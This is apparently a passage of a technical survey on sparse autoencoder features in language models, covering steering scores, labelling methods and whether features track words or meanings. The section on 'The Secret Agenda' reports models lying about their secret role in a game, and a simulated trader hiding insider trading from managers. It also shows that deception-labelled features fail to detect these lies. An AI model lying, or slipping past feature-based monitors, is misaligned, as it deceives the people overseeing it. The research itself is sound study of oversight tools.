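Computing the output score takes only one extra run of the model per feature. But the score comes from a single prompt, "In my experience," and a feature's effect may change with context. Suppose the apology feature promotes "sorry" only when the model is about to complete an apology. Its score on the neutral prompt could then be near zero, just as a feature that fires only on apologies would look inactive on a text about the weather.

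The score also measures only the effect on the next token. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" are active at the line break, before the second line begins, and affect which word ends that line. Steering them had an effect only when applied at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word at that point made the line end with it 70% of the time. A score based on the token right after a neutral prompt could miss this effect.

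The strength of the intervention is also a problem. Suppose the apology feature never goes above 10 on natural text and the strongest feature on the prompt reaches 50. Computing the output score would then add 500 to the apology feature, 50 times its natural maximum, and produce a vector that the model never processes in ordinary use.

In late layers, an addition of this size can almost guarantee the result. As the steering strength $\alpha$ grows, the feature's direction swamps the rest of the vector, and the normalisation before the unembedding removes the difference in length:

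$$\mathrm{LN}(x+\alpha d_i) \longrightarrow \mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

If no layers remain, the model's predictions approach the logit-lens scores of $d_i$, whatever the prompt. A feature whose logit-lens scores concentrate on a few tokens will then get a high output score. This may partly explain why high output scores are more common in late layers. At a normal activation, such a feature could have a much smaller effect.

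Gur-Arieh and colleagues limit the steering strength in their tests so that the next-token probabilities shift by a fixed target, measured in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. When they doubled their targets from 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 1, the test results were similar but the text became more degenerate. They kept the lower targets because the stronger steering no longer reflected how the model would plausibly behave.

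### Layers and steering

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (2,600 and 4,200 features in total), using SAEs with about 16,000 features each. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, input scores fell to near zero and output scores rose. Many features in the middle layers scored low on both.

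Few features scored high on both. One that did has "contact" as its top logit-lens token, yet steering with it made the model repeat "lenses". Another has "missions" as its top token and produced "statement". As with "primary" and "school", the feature may add a trace of a word to the vector, and the later layers may then predict what usually follows that word. A researcher who used the top logit-lens token to label such a feature's output would name the wrong word.

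The researchers then tested whether the output score helps choose features for steering. They generated 50 short continuations for each feature and counted how many of its logit-lens tokens appeared. The average was between 0.5 and 0.6 per continuation. Keeping only features with an output score above 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping the same number of features chosen at random brought no significant gain. Late-layer features averaged about 0.8 without filtering, so choosing late layers doesn't fully explain the improvement. But the improvement is partly built into the test, because the output score and the count are both higher for features that make the model produce their logit-lens tokens.

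AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the intended concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is their harmonic mean, so a text can't score well just by repeating a word related to the concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
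| SAE without filtering, new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues found that filtering raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. They describe the gain as two- to threefold because they compare their filtered results with AxBench's original figures. Their unfiltered run scored higher than those figures, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the language model's ratings are unstable. The filtered average also leaves out the concepts whose features failed the threshold. Even so, the result supports using effects on the output to choose features for steering.

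### VocabProj and TokenChange

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to use the same information to label a feature. In both, a language model writes the label from a list of tokens instead of from texts that activate the feature.

VocabProj applies the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction and gives the language model the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. It needs no texts. TokenChange measures the effect inside the running model. The researchers take 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, fix the feature at a high activation and average the change in each token's logit over all $N = 1{,}024$ positions:

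$$\Delta_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\text{logit}_{v,j}^{\text{steered}} - \text{logit}_{v,j}^{\text{original}}\right)$$

The language model then receives the 20 tokens with the largest increases and the 20 with the largest decreases. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes effects that pass through later layers, and it doesn't depend on a single prompt. But the average can hide an effect that occurs only in certain contexts. A feature that raises the logit of "sorry" by 5 at ten positions and does nothing elsewhere would have an average change of 0.05.

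The researchers used two tests to compare both methods with labels based on top examples. In the input-based test, a language model reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the average peak activation is higher on the first five. In the output-based test, the model being studied generates three sets of texts, one with the feature steered and two with a random feature steered instead. A judge model reads the description and picks the set that best matches it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

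For features in Gemma 2's residual stream, 49.2% of the labels based on top examples passed the output-based test, compared with 56.5% of those from VocabProj and 54.9% of those from TokenChange. The results for other SAEs are less clear. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed, with margins of error between 1.4 and 2.9 points.

| SAE | Test | Top examples | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three |
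|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | Input | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 |
| | Output | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | Input | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 |
| | Output | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | Input | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 50.2 |
| | Output | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.1 |

In these three SAEs, the output-centred methods lose far more on the input test than they gain on the output test, and some of the output differences are too small to matter. The last column shows results for a language model given the activating texts and both token lists. It beats top examples on both tests in every row, though not always by much. The evidence is therefore better for adding output information to the activating texts than for replacing them.

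Passing the input-based test also does little to show whether a feature tracks a word or a concept. Under the test's instructions, the sentences must contain words from the description and represent its concept. Many sentences for the label "apologies" would contain "sorry", so a feature that tracks only that word could pass too.

The team also read the top-example and VocabProj labels of 100 Gemma features that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the tokens suggested a broader concept than the texts did. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. The labels for the remaining 13% had no clear connection. In the last two groups, which make up more than a third of the sample, a label based only on the texts or only on the tokens would leave out something that the other shows.

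The token lists had an unexpected use in finding inputs that activate apparently dead features, which had never fired on a large dataset. For each such feature, the team built about 1,600 short texts, either by writing them from the output-centred descriptions or by combining tokens from the lists. These texts activated 62% of the apparently dead features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLPs. Often a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. A comparison with the same number of random tokens would show how much of this result came from the lists rather than from the large number of attempts.

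VocabProj and TokenChange can only describe a feature through the vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the methods unsuitable for features that words don't naturally express, such as one that tracks a token's position.

### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

If labels based on inputs captured what features do, SAEs with better labels should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they computed an average interpretability score and an average steering score over 100 features, using a form of detection scoring for the first and following AxBench for the second.

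They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Two SAEs form a concordant pair if the one with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score, and a discordant pair if it has the lower one. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{n_{\text{concordant}} - n_{\text{discordant}}}{n_{\text{pairs}}}$$

The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with many active features.

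This supports the view that a good description of a feature's inputs is not enough to predict how useful the feature is for steering. But the study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether, within the same SAE, well-labelled features steer better than poorly labelled ones. Noise in either score would also make the correlation look weaker than it is.

Wang and colleagues also propose a way of selecting features for steering, called Delta Token Confidence. It amplifies a feature and measures how much the model's most likely predictions become more or less certain. If $p_j$ are the $k$ highest next-token probabilities, then

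$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{original}}$$

A lower $C_k$ means higher confidence. With $k=1$, the setting that worked best, raising the top probability from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers $C_k$ by about 1.39. The researchers rank features by how much they change $C_k$ in either direction, test several groups for steering and keep the best group for each SAE.

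On Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score rose from 0.133 without selection to 0.233 with the output score and 0.328 with Delta Token Confidence. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but this figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Compared directly, the average scores for Delta Token Confidence are about 30% higher across the three models. The ranking also varied by SAE. For one architecture on Gemma 2 9B, the output score reached 0.389 and Delta Token Confidence only 0.143.

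After Delta Token Confidence was used to reduce each SAE to its most effective features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. The interpretability score was therefore no longer useful for predicting how well these SAEs steered.

Delta Token Confidence finds features with a large effect, but it doesn't identify what they promote. A feature that makes "sorry" almost certain and one that makes "school" almost certain could have the same value. If steering replaces "the" at a probability of 0.3 with "sorry" at 0.3 as the top token, the value for $k=1$ is zero even though the prediction has changed. The metric is therefore a way to choose features for steering, but a label would still have to come from the tokens themselves.

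### Reading the weights without any texts

Liu and Deng examine features without activation data. They compare the encoder row $w_i$ with the embedding of every token, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. A high score suggests the token tends to activate the feature. For the output, they apply the logit lens to the decoder column. They then count the features that pass their test for a tight cluster of tokens, separately for the input and the output.

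In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, both comparisons find more matching features in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices, features that match input tokens are common in the first layers and almost disappear after the first third of the model. Features that match output tokens are nearly absent at the start and make up over half of those in the last layer.

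The input score compares the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens its decoder direction promotes through the output matrix. An early feature in Llama could respond to one word and still score low, because its decoder direction doesn't line up with the output matrix. The high input scores in Gemma's early layers may depend partly on Gemma's use of the same matrix for input embeddings and output.

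The framework also covers an effect that the logit lens can't show. To decide where attention goes, each attention head in a layer computes a query vector and a key vector for every position, and a position attends most to those whose keys match its query. Liu and Deng pass a feature's decoder direction through the matrices that produce these vectors in the next layer:

$$q_i = W_Q^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i), \qquad k_i = W_K^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

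Here LN is the normalisation before that layer's attention. If $q_i$ and $k_j$ match well, a position where feature $i$ is active tends to attend to positions where feature $j$ is active. For example, a feature could direct attention from the end of an apology back to the admission of fault without directly promoting any word. In both models, the middle layers had the greatest potential for such interactions, which may help explain why many features there have low input and output scores.

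To check these predictions, the researchers ablated features on the texts that activated them most. Removing a feature with a clear output cluster changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a comparison feature of similar size that fired at the same position changed it by a median of 0.02 to 0.13. At the median, removing a feature with a strong predicted effect on queries changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature.

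Ablation removes only what a feature contributed, so these tests avoid the enormous activations used for the output score. But they test each feature on only one text, chosen because the feature is strongest there, and the effect may be smaller or different in other texts. They also test only the decoder, so they don't show whether the word or the apology caused a feature to fire.

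## Do features track a word or its meaning?

The eight-text design can show whether one feature responds to the word "sorry" or to apologies. Researchers have studied how common each kind is by counting the features tied to a single token, and by rewording and translating sentences to see which features keep firing.

### Features tied to one token

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, covers 3.5 million features in five models. It reports that single-token features concentrate in the first layer (layer 0) and become much rarer in larger models. A fuller count by Cho and colleagues covers 3.9 million features in six models. In GPT-2 small, 364 of 294,912 features met their definition, and 331 of these were in layer 0, where they made up only 1.35% of features.

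Such features are natural in an early layer, because attention has copied little from other positions by then. Features in GPT-2 small also change abruptly after layer 0. 87% of layer 0 features have no close counterpart in layer 1, whereas only 16% of layer 1 features have no close counterpart in layer 2.

It is less clear whether other models show the same concentration. In Gemma 2 2B, layer 0 held only 3% of the single-token features, but Cho and colleagues used a different method to find them. It compares each decoder column with every token's embedding and measures how far the best match exceeds the second best. Only features in the top 1% of their layer on this measure qualify, so the method can select at most about 164 of a layer's 16,384 features. This limit makes a concentration like GPT-2's hard to detect.

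The choice of method also affects a figure in both papers, that single-token features appear to be about 46 times as common in Gemma Scope (Google's SAEs for its Gemma models) as in Llama Scope (a set for Llama 3.1 8B). Cho and colleagues found almost none in Llama Scope when they used activations, which they attribute to a conversion from TopK to JumpReLU that changed the activation values. Their decoder method found 2,872 there, all of which fired on the expected token at least once.

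How strictly researchers define a word feature matters even more. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied layer 8 of the same GPT-2 SAEs, where Cho and colleagues found only one single-token feature. When Dooms and Wilhelm gave the model each token on its own, after the start-of-text marker, 76% of the features fired on at least one token. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

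A feature that fires on "sorry", "apologise" and "regret" would fail the stricter definition because no single word dominates, even though any of the three could activate it alone. The single-token test shows only that a feature doesn't need more context. A feature that detects apologies might also pass, since "sorry" alone suggests an apology. It is therefore better to treat the 76% as an upper limit on the share of dictionary features, and the count by Cho and colleagues as a cautious minimum.

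A feature that fires on only one token may not fire everywhere that token occurs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes several features that fire only on apostrophes, each in different contexts. One responds to the apostrophe in "I'll" and "we'll", another to the one in "don't" and "won't". Someone who labeled any of these features "apostrophes" would have the right token but would expect the feature to fire in many places where it doesn't.

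### Why SAE training favours words

Dooms and Wilhelm trace the abundance of word features to two causes. The first is that the model's vector at a position resembles the vector that the current token produces on its own. They compared the final vectors of 38,000 prompts with the vectors of single tokens, and the prompt's last token was often nearly the best match, even in late layers. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens usually gave a good approximation of the prompt's final vector.

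The second cause is that some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others in the training text, so an SAE reduces its error most by learning the common ones well. As expected, the SAEs reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones.

Context can still matter for the model's predictions when the vectors match closely. In a post also called *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm note that the model predicts the next token less well from these approximations than from the real vectors. Information about the wider text may take up only a small part of the vector, in which case an SAE can leave it out with little increase in reconstruction loss.

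Their remedy is to take the job of reconstructing the current token away from the features. A tokenized SAE adds a learned vector $L_t$ for the current token $t$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + L_t$$

The encoder stays the same, but the features now only have to account for what the token's own vector leaves out. Fewer than 5% of features in these SAEs fired strongly on any single token. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated features for complexity, from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which SAE they came from. The average for TopK SAEs rose from 1.7 to 3.0, although they rated only 20 features from each SAE. Since the language model was the same, the number of dictionary features in an SAE depends heavily on how researchers train it and is a poor guide to how much the model relies on words.

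*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* adds a mathematical argument. Suppose every apology contains one stable component of size 3, such as the trace of the word "sorry". The rest of the vector also has a total size of about 3, but it is spread over 100 directions because people apologise in many ways. If the SAE has one decoder column for each direction, all at right angles, an L1 penalty changes each component $c_j$ to

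$$z_j = \text{sign}(c_j)\,\max\!\left(|c_j| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the SAE's penalty shrinks the stable component, which represents the word, from 3 to 2. The other components, which represent the variety, are typically about 0.3 each, so the penalty sets nearly all of them to zero. On average, less than 0.1% of their combined squared size remains.

But this argument applies to anything that stays constant across apologies, not only words. If the model represents the admission of fault with its own direction, an SAE can learn that direction just as easily. So the argument makes dictionary features likely only where the meaning has no stable direction. Researchers can look for such a direction by changing the words and keeping the meaning.

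### The same sentence in four forms

Karne made this test unusually strict by using Serbian, in which a fixed rule converts text between Cyrillic and Latin letters. The test uses 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, split about evenly among news, educational and travel texts. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each version also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, both in the same language and script, for a total of 3,600 texts.

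Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and two native speakers of each language checked them for meaning and naturalness. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the others, usually by changing a few words.

Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features fired at the last token. If $F(s)$ is the set of features active on text $s$, the overlap between two texts is the Jaccard index:

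$$J(s,s') = \frac{|F(s)\cap F(s')|}{|F(s)\cup F(s')|}$$

The index is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The table gives its average over all layers. Because the index is hard to picture, the last column converts it into the number of features two texts would share if each activated 22, the average in layer 31.

| What changes | Texts compared | Overlap | Shared, out of 22 |
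|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian one | 0.13 | 5 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share about seven more features than an unrelated pair does. The sentence and its paraphrase have almost no written words in common, so features tied to English spellings can't explain the difference. Changing the script affects the features less than rewording the sentence does, even though a new script replaces nearly every token.

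The pattern also appeared in smaller Gemma models and in SAEs with 262,144 features instead of 16,384. It appeared in Llama 3.1 8B too, but the average overlap between scripts was lower, at 0.48. Serbian text takes about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin letters, but differences in token count explained only 3% of the variation in overlap.

Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts* (March 2026) had earlier found similar evidence with much less data. It used 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated partner, and five Gemma models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Feature overlap between the two scripts averaged 0.58 for the same sentence, compared with 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap for the same sentence rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the overlap for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. Karne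 concluded that features depend more on meaning than on script, but didn't check whether the labels of individual features held in both scripts.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) seems to contradict this result. It reports that the features associated with a language in its original non-Latin script overlapped little with those for the same language in Latin letters. However, it examined only features chosen for their association with a language, which are the most likely to depend on how that language is written. Text romanised by software is also rare in training data, whereas Serbian speakers use both scripts. The two findings are compatible if a model has some features for meaning and others for a language in its usual script.

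The overlap in the Serbian experiment is limited evidence about word features. Karne read feature activations only at the last token, usually a full stop, because this pooling method most clearly separated related from unrelated texts. Many dictionary features may be inactive at that token, so the overlap doesn't show what share of all features are concept detectors.

The design also varies the wording of a fixed meaning without testing whether a feature still fires when the same word means something else. A feature that fires on "sorry" and its Russian and Serbian equivalents would count as shared even if it also fired on "a sorry state of affairs". Such a feature would track a set of translated words regardless of how they are used.

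### Why labels fail when sets of features overlap

Karne next tested whether the labels of individual features hold across the four forms. For each sentence, Karne took the features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and looked up their labels, written by Claude Sonnet, on Neuronpedia. Another language model then discarded the third of the labels that were about spelling, formatting or a particular language.

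For each remaining pair of a feature and a sentence, the label implies that the feature should also fire on the other versions. The miss rate is the percentage of pairs in which it doesn't:

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 1.11 |
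| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 1.35 |

In layer 53, the features failed to fire on 30.1% of the Serbian translations on average, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The features still fired far more often on Serbian translations than on unrelated sentences, where they were inactive at least 77% of the time.

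These misses are consistent with the high overlap between sets. An overlap of 0.73 means that about 3 of 22 features stop firing when the script changes. The overlap measures how much of a whole set stays active on one sentence, while a label describes how one feature behaves on every sentence that fits. Suppose each of 22 features fires on 80% of Serbian translations, independently of the others. Each sentence would keep about 18 of its features, but any one feature would fire on all of ten translations only 11% of the time. Someone who relied on that feature to monitor the model would often miss the content, even while most of the other features fired.

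The gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller than the miss rates suggest, because Karne selected features using English and Russian text but no Serbian. Each feature had fired on an English sentence, and a paraphrase of that sentence keeps some of its words and structure, so it likely keeps whatever activated the feature. The Russian original has the same advantage because it has the same meaning as the Russian paraphrase used for selection. Even a feature that was equally reliable in all three languages would tend to miss more in Serbian, so Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds.

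This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, because neither Serbian version was used to select the features and the two selection texts used one script each. The difference between scripts is therefore the more trustworthy result. It appeared for every group of topics and was nearly the same when Gemini wrote the labels.

Karne suggests that features work best on the forms the model has seen most. English accounts for 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian for 6% to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and one estimate puts about 70% of Serbian usage in Latin letters. Miss rates rise as the forms get rarer, but this compares only four forms. Tokenisation could also contribute to the gap between scripts. Karne checked how it relates to the overlap between sets, but not to the misses of single features.

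When a feature doesn't fire, it may also be responding too weakly to reach its threshold. The median active feature in layer 31 fired at only 1.67 times its JumpReLU threshold, so a drop of about 40% would silence it. The raw values before thresholding would show whether the feature had stopped responding to the meaning or was responding less strongly. Or another feature may have fired in its place, as happens when a more specific feature absorbs part of a general one.

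A manual check changes the interpretation of many of the misses. Karne examined 60 of them and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's top examples, but only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept, even partly. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on three versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' unclear demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Going by its label, the feature should not have fired on any of them.

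Karne made these judgments alone, knowing which script each feature had missed, and 60 cases allow only a rough estimate. But if the estimate is about right, the label was incomplete even for English in around four in ten misses. The miss rate measures how consistently a feature responds to a sentence, which is only an indirect measure of how often the feature misses the concept in its label.

### A topic and an instance of it

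A feature can respond to a meaning in every language and still have a misleading label. The label "deception", for example, could describe a feature that fires when a text discusses lying or one that fires when the model itself is lying. Web text contains many discussions of deception, but a lie often looks like any other statement. The examples that activate the feature most strongly are therefore likely to support the label "deception" without showing whether the feature would fire on a lie.

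In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked such labels with a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players hide which side they are on. The model receives a transcript of five rounds and learns that it secretly leads the Fascist side, which wins if the other players elect the model president. The other players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but a newly elected president can pardon lies. All 38 models tested, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o, lied at least once.

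The researchers then looked at Gemma Scope features with labels such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech". These features did not activate in most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. The deception features were also mostly inactive on selected examples from earlier work in which a simulated stock trader hid its use of inside information from its managers.

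Steering gave a similar result. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B related to deception, identity and concealment in a snails-and-slugs version of the game. The model still claimed to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs, even with deception features at their minimum. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

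However, suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but made the text much less coherent. Setting a feature for people falling for deception or trickery to its maximum made the model lie in prompts where it otherwise had not, so at least one feature labelled as being about deception could affect whether the model lied.

The same study compared 149 prompts about insider trading, some of which led the model to make the trade and some to refuse. Here the average activations differed clearly between the two groups, but the features with the largest differences had labels that describe the subject matter, such as "securities market regulation" and "financial trading transactions". Because the prompts varied in wording, these features may have distinguished kinds of prompts without representing the decision to break the rules.

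These results are good evidence that a feature isn't a reliable lie detector just because its label contains "deception", but weaker evidence that the SAEs contain no feature for lying. The researchers chose features by searching the labels, so they could have missed a feature with an unrelated label. Some models also played the game only a few times. Finally, the model was told to play ruthlessly to win, and a model may represent a false statement in a game differently from one meant to mislead a user.

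A closer test would keep the answer the same and change only the role. The model would say "I am a Liberal" in two transcripts, once as a Liberal and once as the Fascist leader. A feature for discussions of deception should behave similarly in both, since the rules and accusations are the same, but a feature for lying should fire more strongly when the model is the Fascist leader. The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was easier to test because a division by zero is visible in the code, while recognizing a lie requires knowing what the speaker believes.

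### Early, middle and late layers

The evidence for word features is strongest at the start of the network, at least in GPT-2. In Gemma 3 27B, the feature overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases falls in the first layer or two, then rises to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, or about 16 shared features out of 22. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* independently supports this with its finding that middle-layer features in Gemma 3 4B depend less on a small set of tokens than early or late ones do.

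The middle layers are therefore the best place to look for concept detectors, but we can't tell from a feature's layer alone whether it tracks a word or a meaning. About three quarters of the features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, two thirds of the way through the model, still fired on a single token. The candidate reasoning features that failed the insertion and paraphrase tests also came from middle and later layers. Many of them responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given" rather than to reasoning in general.

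In late layers, the form of the text matters more again. The overlap between Serbian scripts stays high through most of Gemma 3 27B and drops sharply near the output, while the overlap between Serbian and Russian declines throughout the second half of the model. This is plausibly because the model has to choose a next token in the right language and script. Karne is cautious about this explanation, but it is consistent with the miss rates. Between layers 16 and 53, misses on English paraphrases fell by half, while misses on Serbian Cyrillic rose from 21.3% to 34.6%. The smaller Gemma models showed the same growing gap between languages. Karne didn't test labels in other model families.

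No experiment has yet varied words and meanings separately while measuring features in every layer and on more than the last token. Serbian would be useful for this too, because English uses "sorry" for both apologies and condolences, while Serbian often uses "izvini" for the first and "žao mi je" for the second. A feature for apologies should fire on "izvini" and on an English apology, but not on condolences in either language. A feature for the English word should fire on both uses of "sorry" and on neither Serbian phrase.

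## Do activations show what a feature makes the model say?

Rewording and translation can show whether a feature follows a word or a meaning. Someone who plans to steer with the feature or remove it also needs to know how the model's output will change. Many researchers infer this from activations by picking features whose activations rise and fall with a behaviour, expecting that intervening on them will change it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that this inference is not valid in general and measured how badly it can fail.

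### Two functions that fit the same data

Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. A researcher records it on two texts and finds (1, 0) and (2, 0), with outputs of 1 and 2. Both of these functions fit the data perfectly:

$$F(x) = x_1, \qquad G(x) = x_1 + 5x_2$$

Steering along $x_2$ has no effect if the model computes $F$, but each unit of steering adds 5 to the output if it computes $G$. The researcher can't tell which function the model computes, because $x_2$ was zero in both texts. Any correlation or difference of means calculated from these data is the same under $F$ and $G$. The data would also be the same if the 5 were −5 or 1,000, so they don't determine whether steering raises or lowers the output.

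A third text with the state (1, 1) would distinguish $F$ from $G$, since $F$ gives 1 there and $G$ gives 6. But no finite set of texts fully determines the slope. If the output on the third text is 1, for example, the function $x_1 + 5x_2(1-x_2)$ fits all three texts, and its slope in $x_2$ is still close to 5 near $x_2 = 0$. To find the slope, the researcher has to assume something about the function between the recorded points or look inside the model.

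Real activation vectors have far more dimensions in which this can happen. The eight apology texts, read at one token each, can differ along at most seven independent directions, while an activation vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. Most of a feature's decoder direction will usually lie outside those seven.

### The general result

Let $H$ be the model's activations on a prompt and $F(H)$ the log-probability of a given answer. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activations. In steering, the edit is the same multiple of $d_i$ on every prompt. In ablation it is $-z_i d_i$, which varies with the feature's activation. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution as

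$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ gives how fast the output changes with each number in $H$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts. The attribution is therefore the edit's first-order effect, meaning the effect it would have if the output kept changing at its initial rate.

Now let $V$ contain every direction that can be built from differences between recorded activations, and let $\bar{u} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(H)]$ be the average edit. Take any vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$ and any recorded activation $x_0$, and define

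$$F_{\zeta}(x) = F(x) + \zeta^{\top}(x - x_0)$$

The added term is zero on all the recorded data, so $F_\zeta$ and $F$ fit that data equally well. But the attribution under $F_\zeta$ is $\alpha(\Delta) + \bar{u}^{\top}\zeta$. If $\bar{u}$ lies even partly outside $V$, the attribution can take any value, depending on the choice of $\zeta$ (Proposition 1). In the example, $V$ is the $x_1$ axis and $\zeta$ is (0, 5).

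The proposition applies to every score calculated only from recorded activations and outputs, including AUROC and Cohen's $d$. It assumes that adding a linear term to a possible response function gives another possible one. The conclusion may not hold for someone who knows enough about the network to rule out such terms.

The condition on $\bar{u}$ held easily in Guo and colleagues' data. They compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and typically more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the directions in which a group's activations differed. The groups were small, and the researchers don't claim that the same would be true of unlimited text.

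### Why a linear probe and an intervention disagree

A researcher can use a linear probe to predict the effect of an intervention from activations. The researcher projects the last token's vector onto the feature's decoder direction to get a score, then fits a line that predicts the output from the score. If the line's slope is $\beta$, the probe predicts that an edit that raises the score by 2 will raise the output by $2\beta$.

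Let $\rho(\Delta)$ be this prediction and $\gamma = \mathbb{E}[\nabla F(H)]$ the average gradient. Let $v$ be the change in the whole activation that, in the data, accompanies the change in score that the edit makes. Theorem 1 divides the gap between prediction and attribution into three terms:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = \underbrace{\rho(\Delta) - v^{\top}\gamma}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v-\bar{u})^{\top}\gamma}_{\text{omitted variable}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta(H)-\bar{u})^{\top}(\nabla F(H)-\gamma)\big]}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}}$$

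The Stein residual arises when the output is a curved function of the activations, so that the slope of a line fitted across prompts differs from the average of the slopes at the individual prompts.

The omitted-variable term arises because other variables change along with the feature's score. In ordinary apologies, for example, the apology feature's score may rise with a separate representation of the word "sorry". The linear probe's estimate of the feature's effect then includes the effect of both, while steering changes only the feature.

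Steering applies the same edit to every prompt, so the covariance between the edit and the gradient (the model's sensitivity to the edit) is zero. In ablation, the edit varies between prompts and may be largest where the model is most sensitive to it. If so, multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity gives the wrong answer.

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each:

| Activations in the data | Output | Edit | Linear probe's prediction | Attribution | Term responsible |
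|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | Stein residual |
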